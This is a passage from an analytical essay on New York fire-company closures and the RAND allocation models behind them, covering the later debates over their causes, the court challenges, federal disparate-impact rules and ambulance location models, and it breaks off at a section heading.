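Counts of companies also leave out the size of their crews. Thomson notes that in 1975 the department cut engine crews from five to four and ladder crews from six to five. Wolfe says the department lost 19 percent of its workforce and 7 percent of its companies during the fiscal crisis, and cites the smaller figure as evidence of good management. Seven percent of 375 companies is about 26, which is much closer to the critics' count than to a net loss of five.

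### The case against the closures

The Wallaces treat fire as a contagious disease of housing. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an extract from their 1998 book, starts in 1968, when the fire unions forced the city to open 16 companies in poor neighborhoods. Two years later Charles Kirby, the division chief in the South Bronx, reported that these companies would help absorb much of the expected rise in fires. Kirby also thought the city could prevent the rise if it repaired housing and improved sanitation faster than the area decayed.

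In the Wallaces' account, the city then removed fire companies while the decay continued. Fires gutted buildings and forced tenants out. Owners who saw their block declining stopped maintaining their buildings and left, and abandonment spread from building to building as fire did. The cuts, they write, "triggered an epidemic of building fires" and intensified a related epidemic of abandonment. In a later article, *Medical Emergencies and Large Fires* (Wallace and Wallace), they extend the causal chain to public health, including the severity of the first wave of COVID-19 in the Bronx. Each added link needs its own evidence, and the later links cannot be better supported than the claim about fires, on which they depend.

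Flood reaches a similar conclusion using evidence from fire companies. *The Fires Next Time*, a review in New Politics, reports that his book attributes a minority of the fires to arson and argues that officials let normal fires burn out of control. Part of the evidence is the workload of Engine 88 in the Bronx. After the company lost its second section, its number of working fires nearly doubled, and it rose from the city's 39th busiest engine company to its 16th.

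The accounts differ over motive. Flood describes overconfident reformers who trusted a computer model. The Wallaces see a deliberate policy. They cite a 1970 memo in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, used RAND's data on New York alarms to call fires a "leading indicator" of social pathology. In the same memo, Moynihan suggested that the issue of race might benefit from "benign neglect". They also cite Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, who in 1976 urged "planned shrinkage", which meant concentrating service cuts in neighborhoods that were already losing people. Starr made his proposal after the closures, but the Wallaces reply that the city was already practicing it. New Politics argues that Flood was too quick to treat misplaced confidence and racism as alternatives. Motive matters for judging the officials, but it would not have changed a closure's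 effect on a fire.

The dispute reached the modelers' own journal in 1980, when *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Wallace and Wallace, 1980) answered an article by Jan Chaiken, a RAND analyst, on how cities had adopted emergency service models. Wallace and Wallace said the article's appearance raised serious questions of "professional responsibility and competence". In the main criticisms, which Thomson quotes, they said RAND had designed fire service around calculated travel times when it should have used deaths, injuries, damage and workload. They said it had validated its simple models only against its own simulation. They also said the cuts had worsened virtually every measure of firefighting effectiveness, and that this appeared to have set off the spreading epidemic.

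### The replies

In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) objected that the Wallaces had been repeating these allegations for more than three years and that Chaiken's article barely mentioned New York. These were fair complaints about procedure, but they did not show that the Wallaces were wrong.

Citing the 1980 exchange among other studies, Wolfe reports 6.1 deaths per 1,000 fires from 1958 to 1971 and 5.4 from 1972 to 1978. Wolfe also reports that the Wallaces had projected 340 deaths for 1976 and that 289 people died that year.

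However, deaths per fire is a poor test of the Wallaces' claim that the closures multiplied fires. If the number of fires had doubled and each had remained as deadly, twice as many people would have died, but the ratio would not have changed. Total deaths are a better test, and they count somewhat against the claim. Deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department was at its largest, and fell to 245 in 1975, although the city was losing residents throughout the decade.

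Another pair of Wolfe's figures supports the critics. Over O'Hagan's years in charge, deaths per 1,000 fires of all kinds barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.23, while deaths per 1,000 serious fires fell from 112 to 63. Wolfe counts a fire as serious if it required "all hands", meaning every company in the normal first response, or more. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that the share of fires that were serious rose from about 2 percent to 3.5 percent, as one would expect if fires were getting larger. But the closures may not explain the rise. The period begins years before the first closure, and the department had started sending fewer companies at first to many alarms, which could change how many fires counted as "all hands".

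Wolfe's argument about workload is stronger. Flood's "working fires" include burning rubbish. Of the 32,123 fires in the Bronx in 1969, 14,435 were rubbish fires and 10,937 were in buildings, so a company could double its count of working fires without fighting many more building fires. A company that loses its partner will also take over some of the partner's calls. The extra calls tire its crew, which is a real harm, but they are not evidence that more buildings burned.

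RAND had also found that adding a company could create work. In 1967 the department added Engine 85 alongside Engine 82, its busiest company, and expected Engine 82's workload to halve. A year later they were the two busiest engine companies in the city. Dispatchers were supposed to send three engines and two ladders to every alarm but often had fewer available, so the new engine filled out responses to trash fires and false alarms that would otherwise have received fewer engines. Flood counters that Engine 85 also fought real fires on those runs. Both accounts can be true, and the dispute is about how often the extra engine was needed.

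Wolfe's most damaging correction is to Flood's claim, repeated in New Politics, that one Bronx census tract held 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. The census counted 836 housing units there in 1970, not buildings. By 1980 the tract had 1,009 units, and its population had grown from 2,737 to 3,376. But 38 other Bronx tracts lost at least half their housing. In the tract that Flood calls the worst, Wolfe's own table shows that units in older buildings fell from 1,523 to 811, although new construction more than replaced them.

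Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe is presumably O'Hagan's daughter, since the rebuttal answers an old allegation that O'Hagan had sent assistants "to take me to school in Massachusetts". That is a reason for caution about the rebuttal's passages on O'Hagan's character and motives. It matters much less for the fire counts and census figures, which anyone can check.

### Errors in the model

The dispute involves three questions that require different evidence: whether the model was wrong, whether its objective was unfair, and whether the closures caused the destruction. The two sides often argue as if one answer would settle all three, but an accurate model can be used to pursue an unfair objective, and an unfair closure may do little damage.

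The Wallaces were right that RAND relied on simulation to check its models. *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* (Ignall, Kolesar and Walker, 1978) describes using simulations of New York's fire and police operations for this purpose. But the claim that RAND used only simulation was too strong, at least for the square-root law, which Walker reported also checking against field data.

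A more important weakness here is that the stopwatch study of travel times measured conditions calmer than a summer evening in the South Bronx. RAND recruited companies with moderate workloads because it thought the busiest ones had no time to record their runs. It also timed only trips that began at a firehouse, although a busy company may go straight from one fire to the next. Flood goes too far in saying that RAND found traffic had no effect, since the study reported speeds about 20 percent lower in the morning rush.

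A larger problem is that the average travel time of the first engine understates what a busy district loses when a company closes. Suppose ten engine companies cover four square miles and half are out, which RAND considered typical of all fire companies in the Bronx at eight o'clock on a summer evening. With k at 0.55, the next fire is on average 0.49 miles from a free engine. Closing one company raises that distance to 0.55 miles, which adds about six seconds on Walker's curve. But a building fire needs three engines. Once they have gone, two are free for the following fire if the company stayed open, and one if it closed. The closure therefore raises the average distance to that fire from 0.78 to 1.1 miles and adds about 33 seconds.

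Help from neighboring districts would reduce both figures, and in 1974 the department allowed for some of this help by weighting distances according to how often companies were available. Still, a planner who looked only at the first six seconds would consider most of these closures nearly harmless.

### Landlords and insurance

Ansfield's *Born in Flames* (2025) starts with the Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, which Congress authorized in 1968 after insurers threatened to leave inner cities following the urban uprisings of the 1960s. States set up the plans to cover owners whom private insurers had refused, and the plans could not reject a building because of its neighborhood. Insurers pooled the losses, so none had much reason to be careful. Many plans paid out more than a building's market value, so an owner could gain far more from a fire than from repairs. According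 to *Who Burned the Bronx?*, a review in The New Republic, one landlord paid $5,000 for a brownstone that was insured for $250,000.

Summaries differ on which fires Ansfield attributes to landlords. New Books Network's *Bench Ansfield, "Born in Flames"* attributes the "vast majority of the fires" to them. *Sparking an idea* (2025), from Temple University, where Ansfield teaches, says that landlords set "the most destructive fires".

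The narrower version is easier to defend. Fire marshals confirmed arson in 3,600 to 4,600 fires a year between 1972 and 1977, or 7 to 9 percent of the number of building fires in 1977. Marshals did not investigate every suspicious fire, and a senior chief, Francis Cruthers, estimated that a full effort would have found 25 to 40 percent of building fires to be deliberate. Even 40 percent is a minority, and it includes fires set by people other than landlords. But a landlord who wants the insurance money needs the building to burn thoroughly, so a minority of fires could have caused most of the damage.

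Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *The Bronx Is Burning*, tested the effect of the insurance plans with the kind of comparison that is missing from the debate over fire companies. They used old city directories to find neighborhoods in 26 cities that insurers had been leaving between 1940 and 1967, where owners were most likely to need a FAIR plan. Then they compared changes in housing before and after 1968:

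effect = (change where insurers left − change where they stayed, in states with early FAIR plans) − (the same difference in other states)

The second bracket removes the usual change in neighborhoods that insurers abandon. The remaining loss is 313 pre-war homes per affected tract, or about 30 percent of the 1950 average. Rental and multi-family buildings account for the loss, and the effect on owner-occupied homes was small. This fits the insurance explanation well, since owners who live in their buildings would lose their homes by burning them. The same method showed no effect in neighborhoods that law firms had left, which makes a general flight of businesses a less likely cause.

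The evidence on fires is weaker because it comes from comparing whole cities. Cities in states with early plans had 32 percent more building fires after 1968 than expected from the comparison, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 68 percent. If the 32 percent estimate is right, the plans caused about a quarter of the fires in those cities, a very large effect for an insurance rule, and other causes account for the rest.

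### Whether the closures caused the destruction

Fires were rising well before the first closure. The Wallaces themselves date the faster spread to 1968, the year the city added companies. The Bronx had begun losing residents in the 1950s. In the 26 cities Ellen and colleagues studied, about a third of the housing loss they attribute to FAIR plans had appeared by 1970, two years before New York's first round of closures. So the closures did not start the decline, but they could have made it worse.

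The department's annual reports, which Wolfe reproduces, give a rough picture of what happened next.

| Building fires | 1969 | 1976 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx, occupied buildings | 9,052 | 9,383 | 7,937 |
| Bronx, vacant buildings | 1,885 | 4,613 | 2,127 |
| Rest of the city, all buildings | 36,555 | 42,814 | 34,616 |

Building fires rose by 28 percent in the Bronx between 1969 and 1976, and by 17 percent elsewhere. Nearly 90 percent of the Bronx increase was in vacant buildings, though the comparison is imperfect because by 1976 the department was counting partly vacant, deteriorating buildings as vacant. Closing fire companies does not by itself empty buildings, so any explanation of the increase also has to account for the vacancies. The Wallaces would say that earlier fires drove people out, while Ansfield would point to owners who had more to gain from an insurance payment than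 from tenants.

By 1978, building fires in the Bronx had fallen 28 percent from 1976, without any general restoration of the closed companies. This seems to weaken the critics' case, but it does not show that the closures were harmless. The department had rehired nearly all of its laid-off firefighters by the end of 1976, and a wave of fires can also end because few buildings are left to burn.

The hardest problem is that the closures and the fires were in the same places. The department had put extra companies where fires were frequent, and it later removed companies from those areas because others were nearby. Closures and destruction would therefore overlap whether or not one had caused the other. Insurers had also withdrawn from the South Bronx and northern Brooklyn, so the insurance explanation has the same problem within New York. Ellen and colleagues could avoid this problem because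 other cities had FAIR plans without New York's closures, and their housing result holds when they leave out any one city.

Nobody made a similar comparison for the fire companies by matching neighborhoods that lost a company with others that had the same fire rate but kept theirs, then following both. The Wallaces rightly complain that the cuts "never received proper impact assessment", but the lack of one weakens their own claim as well as the department's reassurances. On the available evidence, the closures and smaller crews probably made some fires worse in districts that already had too few companies free to respond. The evidence that they were the main cause of the destruction is much weaker, and there is better evidence for the role of the insurance plans.

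### The fairness of the objective

People could reasonably object to the closures even if they caused no extra fires. Cutting a second section in the South Bronx made sense if the goal was equal service for areas in the same hazard class, but not if the goal was to allocate service by need.

New Politics reports Flood's charge that RAND, at O'Hagan's request, redesigned its models so that companies in poor neighborhoods competed only with one another. Wolfe finds no evidence that O'Hagan manipulated the results. But hazard classes can have much the same effect without manipulation, because an official who compares busy districts only with each other may never consider taking a company from a quiet one. Quiet areas did lose some companies. Over Wolfe's period, Queens lost four and gained none, and Staten Island lost two and gained one.

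### The closure lists of 2003 and 2011

Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six engine companies in May 2003, four of them in Brooklyn, which was expected to save about $8 million. Gotham Gazette reported that the fire department defended the choice by predicting that response times in five of the six areas would stay below the city average of 4 minutes 46 seconds. That summer, response times rose in five of the six areas, mostly by no more than the department had estimated. Opponents pointed out that these figures covered only the first engine to arrive, while a serious fire needs at least two engines and a ladder company. A review panel approved the closures by five votes to two but did not publish detailed findings. The mayor and the fire department had appointed the five members who voted in favor, and the City Council speaker had appointed the two who voted against.

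In May 2011 the department proposed to close 20 more companies. It considered response times for the first and second companies to arrive, the number of fires each company had fought in occupied buildings, and its total number of runs. The last two criteria should have protected busy companies. But Thomson's maps showed that 21 of the 26 companies on the two lists were in or beside the busiest areas, much like 27 of the 35 cuts in the 1970s. Thomson infers that keeping the average response time low outweighed the other criteria.

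The count of 21 is less decisive than it sounds, because Thomson does not say how many of the city's other companies are also in or beside those areas. If two thirds of them were, about 17 of 26 companies chosen at random would be there. The comparison of neighborhoods also needs to account for population. Census tracts with many serious fires averaged 16.5 of them between 2002 and 2010, against 4.8 in other tracts, but they also had almost twice as many residents, so their rate per resident was a little under twice as high. They were still poorer, with 22 percent of residents below the poverty line compared with 14 percent.

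Better measures were available. In 2008 the department asked Thomson to find a way to report property losses, and Thomson obtained five years of insurance payments for fires in all five boroughs. Neither the report nor the data was ever made public.

Thomson's explanation for the repeated pattern is persuasive and does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith. When budgets grow, the city adds companies where fires are frequent, which shortens response times there. When budgets shrink, those short response times make the same areas look overserved, even though fires are still frequent there.

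In the city with two districts, the dense district has seven companies for 900 calls a year, and the sprawling one has three for 100. A department that always closed a company where the average trip was shortest would close six of the seven in the dense district before closing any in the sprawling one. The remaining company in the dense district would answer all 900 calls, and its average trip, at one mile, would still be shorter than the 1.15 miles in the sprawling district.

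## Court challenges to the fire closures

Residents and firefighters tried to stop the New York closures in federal court in 1972 and 1974, and a group of elected officials tried again in state court in 2003. They lost each time. The judges considered whether the city had discriminated by race or broken its own procedures, but they did not question the department's choice of objective.

### Maye v. Lindsay and equal effort

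On November 8, 1972, Fire Commissioner Robert Lowery announced that in two weeks the department would disband six engine companies and move seven other units. On November 17, Michael Maye, the president of the firefighters' union, sued along with another firefighter and residents of all five boroughs. They argued that the city was failing to protect poor minority neighborhoods, where fires had increased much faster than elsewhere. The judge heard the case on November 21 and ruled on the 22nd, the day the changes took effect.

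In *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would halt the plan until a full trial. Judge Stewart of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused. Stewart agreed that they had raised a substantial constitutional question, but thought they had not shown that these thirteen changes would do irreparable harm. Most of their statistics concerned whether existing protection was adequate. Only a retired fire chief's affidavit dealt with the changes themselves, and no figures supported it on that point. Lowery, on the other side, swore that such a late injunction would "wreak havoc" in the department.

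By Lowery's own figures, the changes would reduce the number of engines serving Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant from 72 to 67, a loss of 7 percent, while the city as a whole was disbanding under 2 percent of its 377 units. By the square-root law, the average trip in those areas would lengthen by about 4 percent with every engine free, or about 8 percent with 36 engines already out. These average increases are modest, and Stewart had some reason to doubt that they amounted to irreparable harm. But Stewart also called the data on specific consequences sparse, and the department had a model that could have supplied such data.

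Stewart drew on *Beal v. Lindsay*, which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, had decided earlier in 1972. Black and Puerto Rican residents near Crotona Park in the Bronx had complained that the park was full of broken glass and abandoned cars, while three parks in whiter areas were spotless. The city answered that it assigned far more workers to Crotona than to the other parks, which were five to fourteen times as large, and that vandals undid their work. Judge Friendly held that a city in this position meets its constitutional duty through "equal input", even if the results are unequal, and that any further effort was a matter of policy. He added that federal courts must not demand "standards of precision that are unattainable in the process of government".

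Equal input, the principle of equal resources, appeals to judges because a court can count park workers without deciding how clean a park must be or blaming the city for vandalism. But equal input needs a denominator, since equal numbers of fire companies per resident, per square mile and per fire are three different allocations. When Friendly compared the parks, he allowed for heavier use of Crotona's open ground. The equivalent for fire protection would be to compare companies with the number of fires. Neither judge in the federal fire cases did this, though it would have helped Maye's side considerably.

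In *Beal*, Judge Friendly also accepted the principle of *Hawkins v. Town of Shaw*, a Mississippi case about much worse services in Black neighborhoods than in white ones. The principle was that serious and continued discrimination in a city's level of effort was unconstitutional even without direct proof of ill will. For a few years, residents could therefore challenge an allocation for its effects.

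### Towns v. Beame

On November 27, 1974, O'Hagan announced that eight more companies would close at 9 a.m. on Saturday, December 14. This gave opponents seventeen days to find lawyers, gather evidence and get a ruling. Judge Cannella of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York heard evidence in *Towns v. Beame* (1974) on December 12 and 13 and decided the case on December 13.

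Cannella first narrowed the dispute to race. He reasoned that fire protection was important but not a fundamental constitutional right, so the city did not need an especially strong reason to reduce it. Questions about the quality and even the inequality of city services were ordinarily for elected officials to decide. Nobody had accused the city of ill will, so the plaintiffs had to show that the closures would disproportionately affect nonwhite residents.

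The plaintiffs' witnesses on the racial makeup of the eight areas were a former deputy fire chief, a fire lieutenant and a state assemblyman, none of them a demographer. Their testimony indicated that seven of the areas were between 90 and 99 percent minority. Judge Cannella received census material in his chambers at two o'clock on the afternoon of the ruling, and after looking at it he doubted that more than five areas qualified. He nevertheless assumed that seven did and found a prima facie case, meaning there was enough evidence that the city had to answer it.

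Seven closures in mainly minority areas would be much less likely to occur by chance than five. If a third of the city's companies served such areas, closing eight companies at random would include seven or more of them about once in 390 tries, but five or more about once in 11. The opinion doesn't give the actual citywide share, which is needed to judge how unusual either number was.

The city could still win by showing that racially neutral criteria had produced the result. It relied on a fire chief's testimony, reports by RAND and a sworn statement from O'Hagan. According to O'Hagan, the department had surveyed the whole city and identified seven types of fire hazard in 21 regions. The department then used the allocation model to find areas where the average response time was lower than in similar areas. Staff chose companies within those areas after calculating the effect on distances,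 response times and workload. O'Hagan said the neighboring companies had enough capacity to provide adequate protection.

Cannella accepted this. He found that the city had chosen the eight companies solely on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data", and that their neighborhoods were "a fortuitous circumstance". In the city's favor, it had done the analysis before making the choice, so the model was not an excuse that lawyers had developed for the hearing, and the plaintiffs had no evidence of earlier discrimination.

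### What the hearing left out

A criterion can be neutral about race and still contain a value choice. The department's data could show that engines reached one region faster than another, but not that the two regions ought to have the same response time. The department aimed for equal response times, a form of equal service, and Cannella never asked why that was the right aim. Someone who favored service by need would have compared fires per company, and someone who gave priority to the worst served would have protected the areas with the longest waits.

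Cannella described the city's aim as equalizing fire protection in one passage and as minimizing the risk to life and property throughout the city in another. These aims can require different closures. The procedure that O'Hagan described also measured only distance, time and workload, not lives or property.

The hazard classes deserved attention too, because the department and its analysts drew them, and their choices could determine which neighborhood lost a fire company. With seven classes for 21 regions, the average class had three regions, so a region might have only two others as its "similar areas." Suppose that three tenement regions have average travel times of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 minutes, and that three row-house regions have times of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.5. The fastest tenement region is 20 percent below its class average and the fastest row-house region is 13 percent below, so the tenement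 region loses a company. Now suppose that an analyst puts the slowest tenement region in a separate class because its buildings are wooden. The fastest tenement region is then only 11 percent below its class average, so the row-house region loses the company instead, even though nothing has changed in either neighborhood.

O'Hagan swore that the department had "carefully studied all the alternatives", and Cannella thought the city's approach was consistent with using the least restrictive alternative. But the opinion describes no other list of companies to close, and it does not mention the trade-off parameter or what the model would have recommended at another setting. The city's claim that it had little choice would have been much stronger if the same regions had lost companies at every reasonable setting. If equalizing workloads had instead moved half of the cuts to quiet districts, the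 plaintiffs would have had a specific decision to attack.

The word "fortuitous" was wrong. The department had reinforced busy firehouses, so a search for places where help was unusually close was likely to lead back to them. Anyone who knew the selection rule and had a map of firehouses could have predicted this without knowing anything about race.

Much of this is more than a judge could be expected to discover in two days, and the opinion mentions no rival allocation from the plaintiffs. Cannella also had good reasons to leave the choice of objective to the city. The city was in a budget crisis, and a judge who ordered equal workloads would have replaced the commissioner's value choice with one that no elected official had made. But those reasons did not justify describing the objective as a product of the data. Cannella could have refused the injunction and still recorded that the city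 had preferred one kind of equality to others, which would have shown the City Council that this preference was open to debate.

### Proof of intent after 1976

The legal basis for suits like this one soon became much narrower. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black candidates for the Washington, D.C., police force challenged a test that disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The U.S. Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone do not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Challengers must prove a discriminatory purpose, although a court may infer one from all the relevant facts, including the unequal effect.

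Under this standard, the prima facie case in *Towns* would almost certainly fail, because the plaintiffs relied on statistics and did not allege ill will. The city might then never have to explain its model. Under the earlier test, the plaintiffs had not saved the fire companies, but O'Hagan had to describe the method under oath.

The intent standard is poorly suited to allocation models. A planner can choose hazard classes and an objective without thinking about race, and the resulting closures may still be almost entirely in minority neighborhoods. In a constitutional case, evidence of what officials wanted, such as the memos and speeches the Wallaces collected, now counts for more than evidence of how long people waited for an engine.

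### State review of the 2003 closures

Opponents who cannot prove intent can turn to state law, which lets a New York court annul a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it has no sound basis in reason or disregards the facts. Marty Markowitz, Brooklyn's borough president, and other elected officials challenged Bloomberg's closures on this ground in the Supreme Court, Kings County, which is a trial court despite its name. Judge James Starkey decided *Matter of Markowitz v Bloomberg* in October 2003, several months after the companies had closed.

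The officials argued that the department's analysis had ignored how companies depend on one another. This was a serious argument, and the closest any of the three suits came to challenging a model's assumptions. The department had partly addressed it, since its staff used a computerized siting model, considered the activity of nearby companies and predicted response times for the second engine as well as the first. Starkey held that the decisions had a sound basis because the closures were few and response times would not suffer significantly. He added that managerial decisions by the executive branch were not a proper subject for judicial analysis.

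Whether the effect was significant depends on the baseline. The department expected the first engine's average response to lengthen by 33 seconds in the East Harlem area and by 72 seconds in Greenpoint, from 3 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 21. That is a 38 percent increase for a Greenpoint resident, but a planner comparing neighborhoods could answer that the response would still be faster than the 4 minutes 37 seconds expected in East Harlem.

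Nobody seems to have checked the figures in the opinion very closely. Engine 36 ranks fifth in the city with 172 runs to fires in occupied buildings, while Engine 209 ranks 39th despite having more runs, 287. In Engine 261's area, the response time of the first engine to arrive rises from 4 minutes 8 seconds to 5 minutes 10 seconds, an increase of 62 seconds, but the stated increase is 58. These mistakes probably did not affect the outcome, but they suggest that a court does not read a table of model results closely when it has already decided to defer to the people who produced it.

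The procedure for closing a fire company had improved since the 1970s. The city charter now required the department to give 45 days' written notice, with supporting documents, to the council members, community boards and borough presidents whose districts the company served. The department sent 29 notices but missed two, both for Engine 261, which was based in Queens but also served Roosevelt Island as the second engine to arrive. In May, Starkey advised the city to correct the mistake and keep the company open for another 45 days. The city refused, and its lawyers argued that closing a company did no irreparable harm because the city could restore it just as easily. The officials later asked the city to restore the company for 45 days, but the lawyers objected that this would be expensive.

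Starkey ruled that the city had violated the charter but ordered no remedy. He called it a very close question. His reasons were that the omission was an honest mistake and that the people who should have received notice already knew enough to protest. He wrote that a deliberate violation would have called for a radically different approach.

The notice rule gave opponents time, and the fire commissioner testified at length before the City Council. But the supporting documents only had to be detailed enough to start a discussion, and the ruling did not require the department to reveal which companies would have closed under other criteria. The officials also asked for an environmental impact statement, which was probably their most useful demand because such statements have to compare alternatives. Starkey rejected it on the ground that closing six units out of more than 355 was routine administration.

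### Federal rules on unequal effects

Federal funding rules once offered another basis for a challenge. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, as many fire and police departments do. The Supreme Court reads the statute to cover only intentional discrimination, but for decades the regulations under it also covered disparate impact (unequal effects without discriminatory intent). The Justice Department's regulations prohibited "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect, and from 1973 they applied the same test to the location of facilities. In principle, these regulations suited a dispute about firehouses much better than the Constitution did after *Davis*.

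In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), however, the Supreme Court held that private citizens could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations. Residents could only ask a federal agency to act for them, and that option has largely gone. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted its disparate-impact provisions on December 10, including those on methods of administration and the location of facilities. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on June 11. The Department of Homeland Security followed later that month with *Rescinding Portions of DHS Title VI Regulations* (2026), which also applies to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a source of grants for local fire departments. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*,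 the Department of Health and Human Services issued its rule on July 24, effective immediately and without public comment. In August HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed the same change.

The departments argue that the old regulations went beyond the statute. They also argue that a city worried about liability would have to study the racial effects of its decisions and might then adjust them by race, which the Constitution severely restricts. The statutory argument is fairly strong, since the Supreme Court had already noted in *Sandoval* that the regulations prohibited conduct the law allows. The concern about racial balancing is less convincing for allocation models, because a city can run its model at several settings and publish the waiting times in every district without classifying anyone by race. The concern would apply if the city then chose a setting because of its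 racial results. The Department of Homeland Security considered the view that looking at effects can uncover subtle discrimination, or indifference to needless barriers, but judged that other concerns outweighed it.

Some legal options remain. Title VI still prohibits intentional discrimination, and Homeland Security's rule still lets agencies use data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intent. The rule also keeps an instruction that recipients of the department's funds should have racial and ethnic data on who benefits. NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies, notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but that law is at best an indirect way to challenge the closing of a fire company. Some states have their own laws against discriminatory effects, and Chicago residents relied on one in a long suit over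 police deployment. Even these laws are in some doubt, because the 2025 order told the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides them, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

The constitutional test may also change. In 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide what evidence people need to show that a school admissions policy that does not mention race is racially discriminatory, Law360 reported in *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*. The ruling could affect how much a pattern like seven minority areas out of eight counts as evidence that a city intended it.

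## Ambulance location models and the choice between town and country

Unlike the judges in the New York fire department cases, ambulance planners have to choose an objective, because the same service often covers a town and the surrounding countryside, and a few ambulances cannot be close to both. Since 1971 researchers have developed a series of models for placing ambulances. Each was meant to fix a practical fault in earlier ones, but each also changed how much a call from the country counts relative to a call from the town.

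### Covering everyone, or as many people as possible

Toregas, Swain and colleagues (1971), in *The Location of Emergency Service Facilities*, treated the task as a "set covering" problem. The planner chooses a limit of time or distance and lists, for each area, every possible station site within that limit. The model finds the smallest number of stations that leaves no area without one:

minimize x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ

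subject to, for every area i: (sum of xⱼ over the sites within S of area i) ≥ 1

There are m possible sites, xⱼ is 1 if a station opens at site j and 0 if it does not, and S is the limit. The model does not include the number of calls, so a hamlet with one call a year has the same claim to a station as a city centre. Service is equal in the basic sense that everyone is within the limit, although some people are much closer than others.

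The trouble comes when money is short. If the model requires twelve stations and the county can afford eight, it gives no guidance on which eight to build. In 1974 Church and ReVelle, in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem*, fixed the number of stations instead and tried to leave as few people as possible outside the limit:

maximize a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

subject to, for every area i: yᵢ ≤ (sum of xⱼ over the sites within S of area i)

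and x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ = M

Here aᵢ is the population of area i, or its number of calls, and M is the number of stations that the budget allows. The variable yᵢ is 1 if area i counts as covered and 0 otherwise. The first constraint lets yᵢ be 1 only if at least one station opens within the limit.

Because the objective includes aᵢ, covering a more populous area counts for more. On a test network of 30 places, Church and ReVelle needed twelve stations to cover everyone but only eight to cover 90 percent. They suggested that 90 percent might be quite acceptable, and that the savings could improve the service in other ways. That is reasonable, but the people left out will usually be those in small places far from the others. The objective also counts everyone beyond the distance limit the same, whether they are just outside it or an hour away.

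As a remedy, the same article proposed requiring everyone to be within a second, longer limit, T, of a station. This can greatly reduce the number of people within the shorter limit. On another network, with 55 places and 640 people, five stations could bring 609 people within 10 units of distance, but 12 people, in four places, were more than 15 units from any station. When everyone had to be within 15 units, the best plan covered only 354 people within 10. Bringing those 12 people inside the longer limit therefore left 255 more people outside the shorter one, or about 21 for each person helped.

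That ratio exaggerates the harm if most of the 255 went from 9 units away to 11, while the 12 had been 30 units away. A count of people inside and outside a limit doesn't measure how far they are from it.

### One ambulance and two sites

As with the three garages, the choice of limit can decide where a single ambulance goes. Suppose it serves a town with 900 calls a year and a village with 100. From site X, it would reach the town in 4 minutes and the village in 25. From site Y, it would reach both in 9.

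| Measure | Site X | Site Y |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reached within 8 minutes | 90% | 0% |
| Calls reached within 10 minutes | 90% | 100% |
| Average response time | 6.1 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Worst response time | 25 minutes | 9 minutes |

Maximal covering selects X with an 8-minute limit and Y with a 10-minute limit. The longer limit favors the village because a site between the two places can count as covering both. *Service Location Optimization Model for Improving Rural Emergency Medical Services* (He, Qin and colleagues, 2018) cites a similar result by McLay and Mayorga, who found that planning for a longer travel time saved more lives in rural areas but fewer in urban ones.

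Set covering also selects Y if the limit is 10 minutes. If the limit is 8, an ambulance from either site would arrive at the village too late, so the service would need a second ambulance at a third site. An outer limit of 15 minutes for everyone rules out X, and the share of calls reached within 8 minutes then falls from 90 percent to zero.

### Ambulances that are already out

These models assume that an ambulance is always waiting at its station. Daskin (1983), in *A Maximum Expected Covering Location Model*, allowed for the chance that every ambulance close enough to help is busy with another call. The expected coverage objective is

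maximize a₁(1 − q^k₁) + a₂(1 − q^k₂) + … + aₙ(1 − q^kₙ)

The busy fraction, q, is the share of time that an average ambulance is unavailable, and kᵢ is the number of ambulances based within the limit of area i. If each ambulance is busy half the time, one covers an area's calls 50 percent of the time, two cover them 75 percent of the time, and three cover them 87.5 percent of the time. The kth ambulance adds aᵢ(1 − q)q^(k−1), so each adds less than the one before.

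This correction is sensible, but it lets a town's backup compete with a village's only ambulance. Suppose the town and the village are too far apart to share ambulances. A second ambulance in the town adds 900(1 − q)q to the total, and the first in the village adds 100(1 − q). The town's second ambulance adds more whenever q is greater than 100/900, or about 11 percent. If ambulances are busy 15 percent of the time, the village gets the third one that the service buys. At 35 percent it gets the fourth, and at 50 percent the fifth. The village comes later in the order only because the crews are busier, since its needs are the same in all three cases.

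The formula also tends to overstate the value of backup, because it assumes that ambulances are busy independently of one another, when in practice they tend to be busy at the same time. If two ambulances are both out for the same half of the day, they cover 50 percent of calls, but the formula gives 75 percent. A planner who relies on it may therefore overestimate how many more calls the town's second ambulance would cover.

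The problem hardly arises in very rural places. He et al. found that most stations in South Dakota were in use less than 2 percent of the time, so their model does not account for ambulances being busy. If ambulances were busy 2 percent of the time, a town would need more than 50 times as many calls as a village to get a second ambulance before the village got its first.

### The northern base in Vestfold

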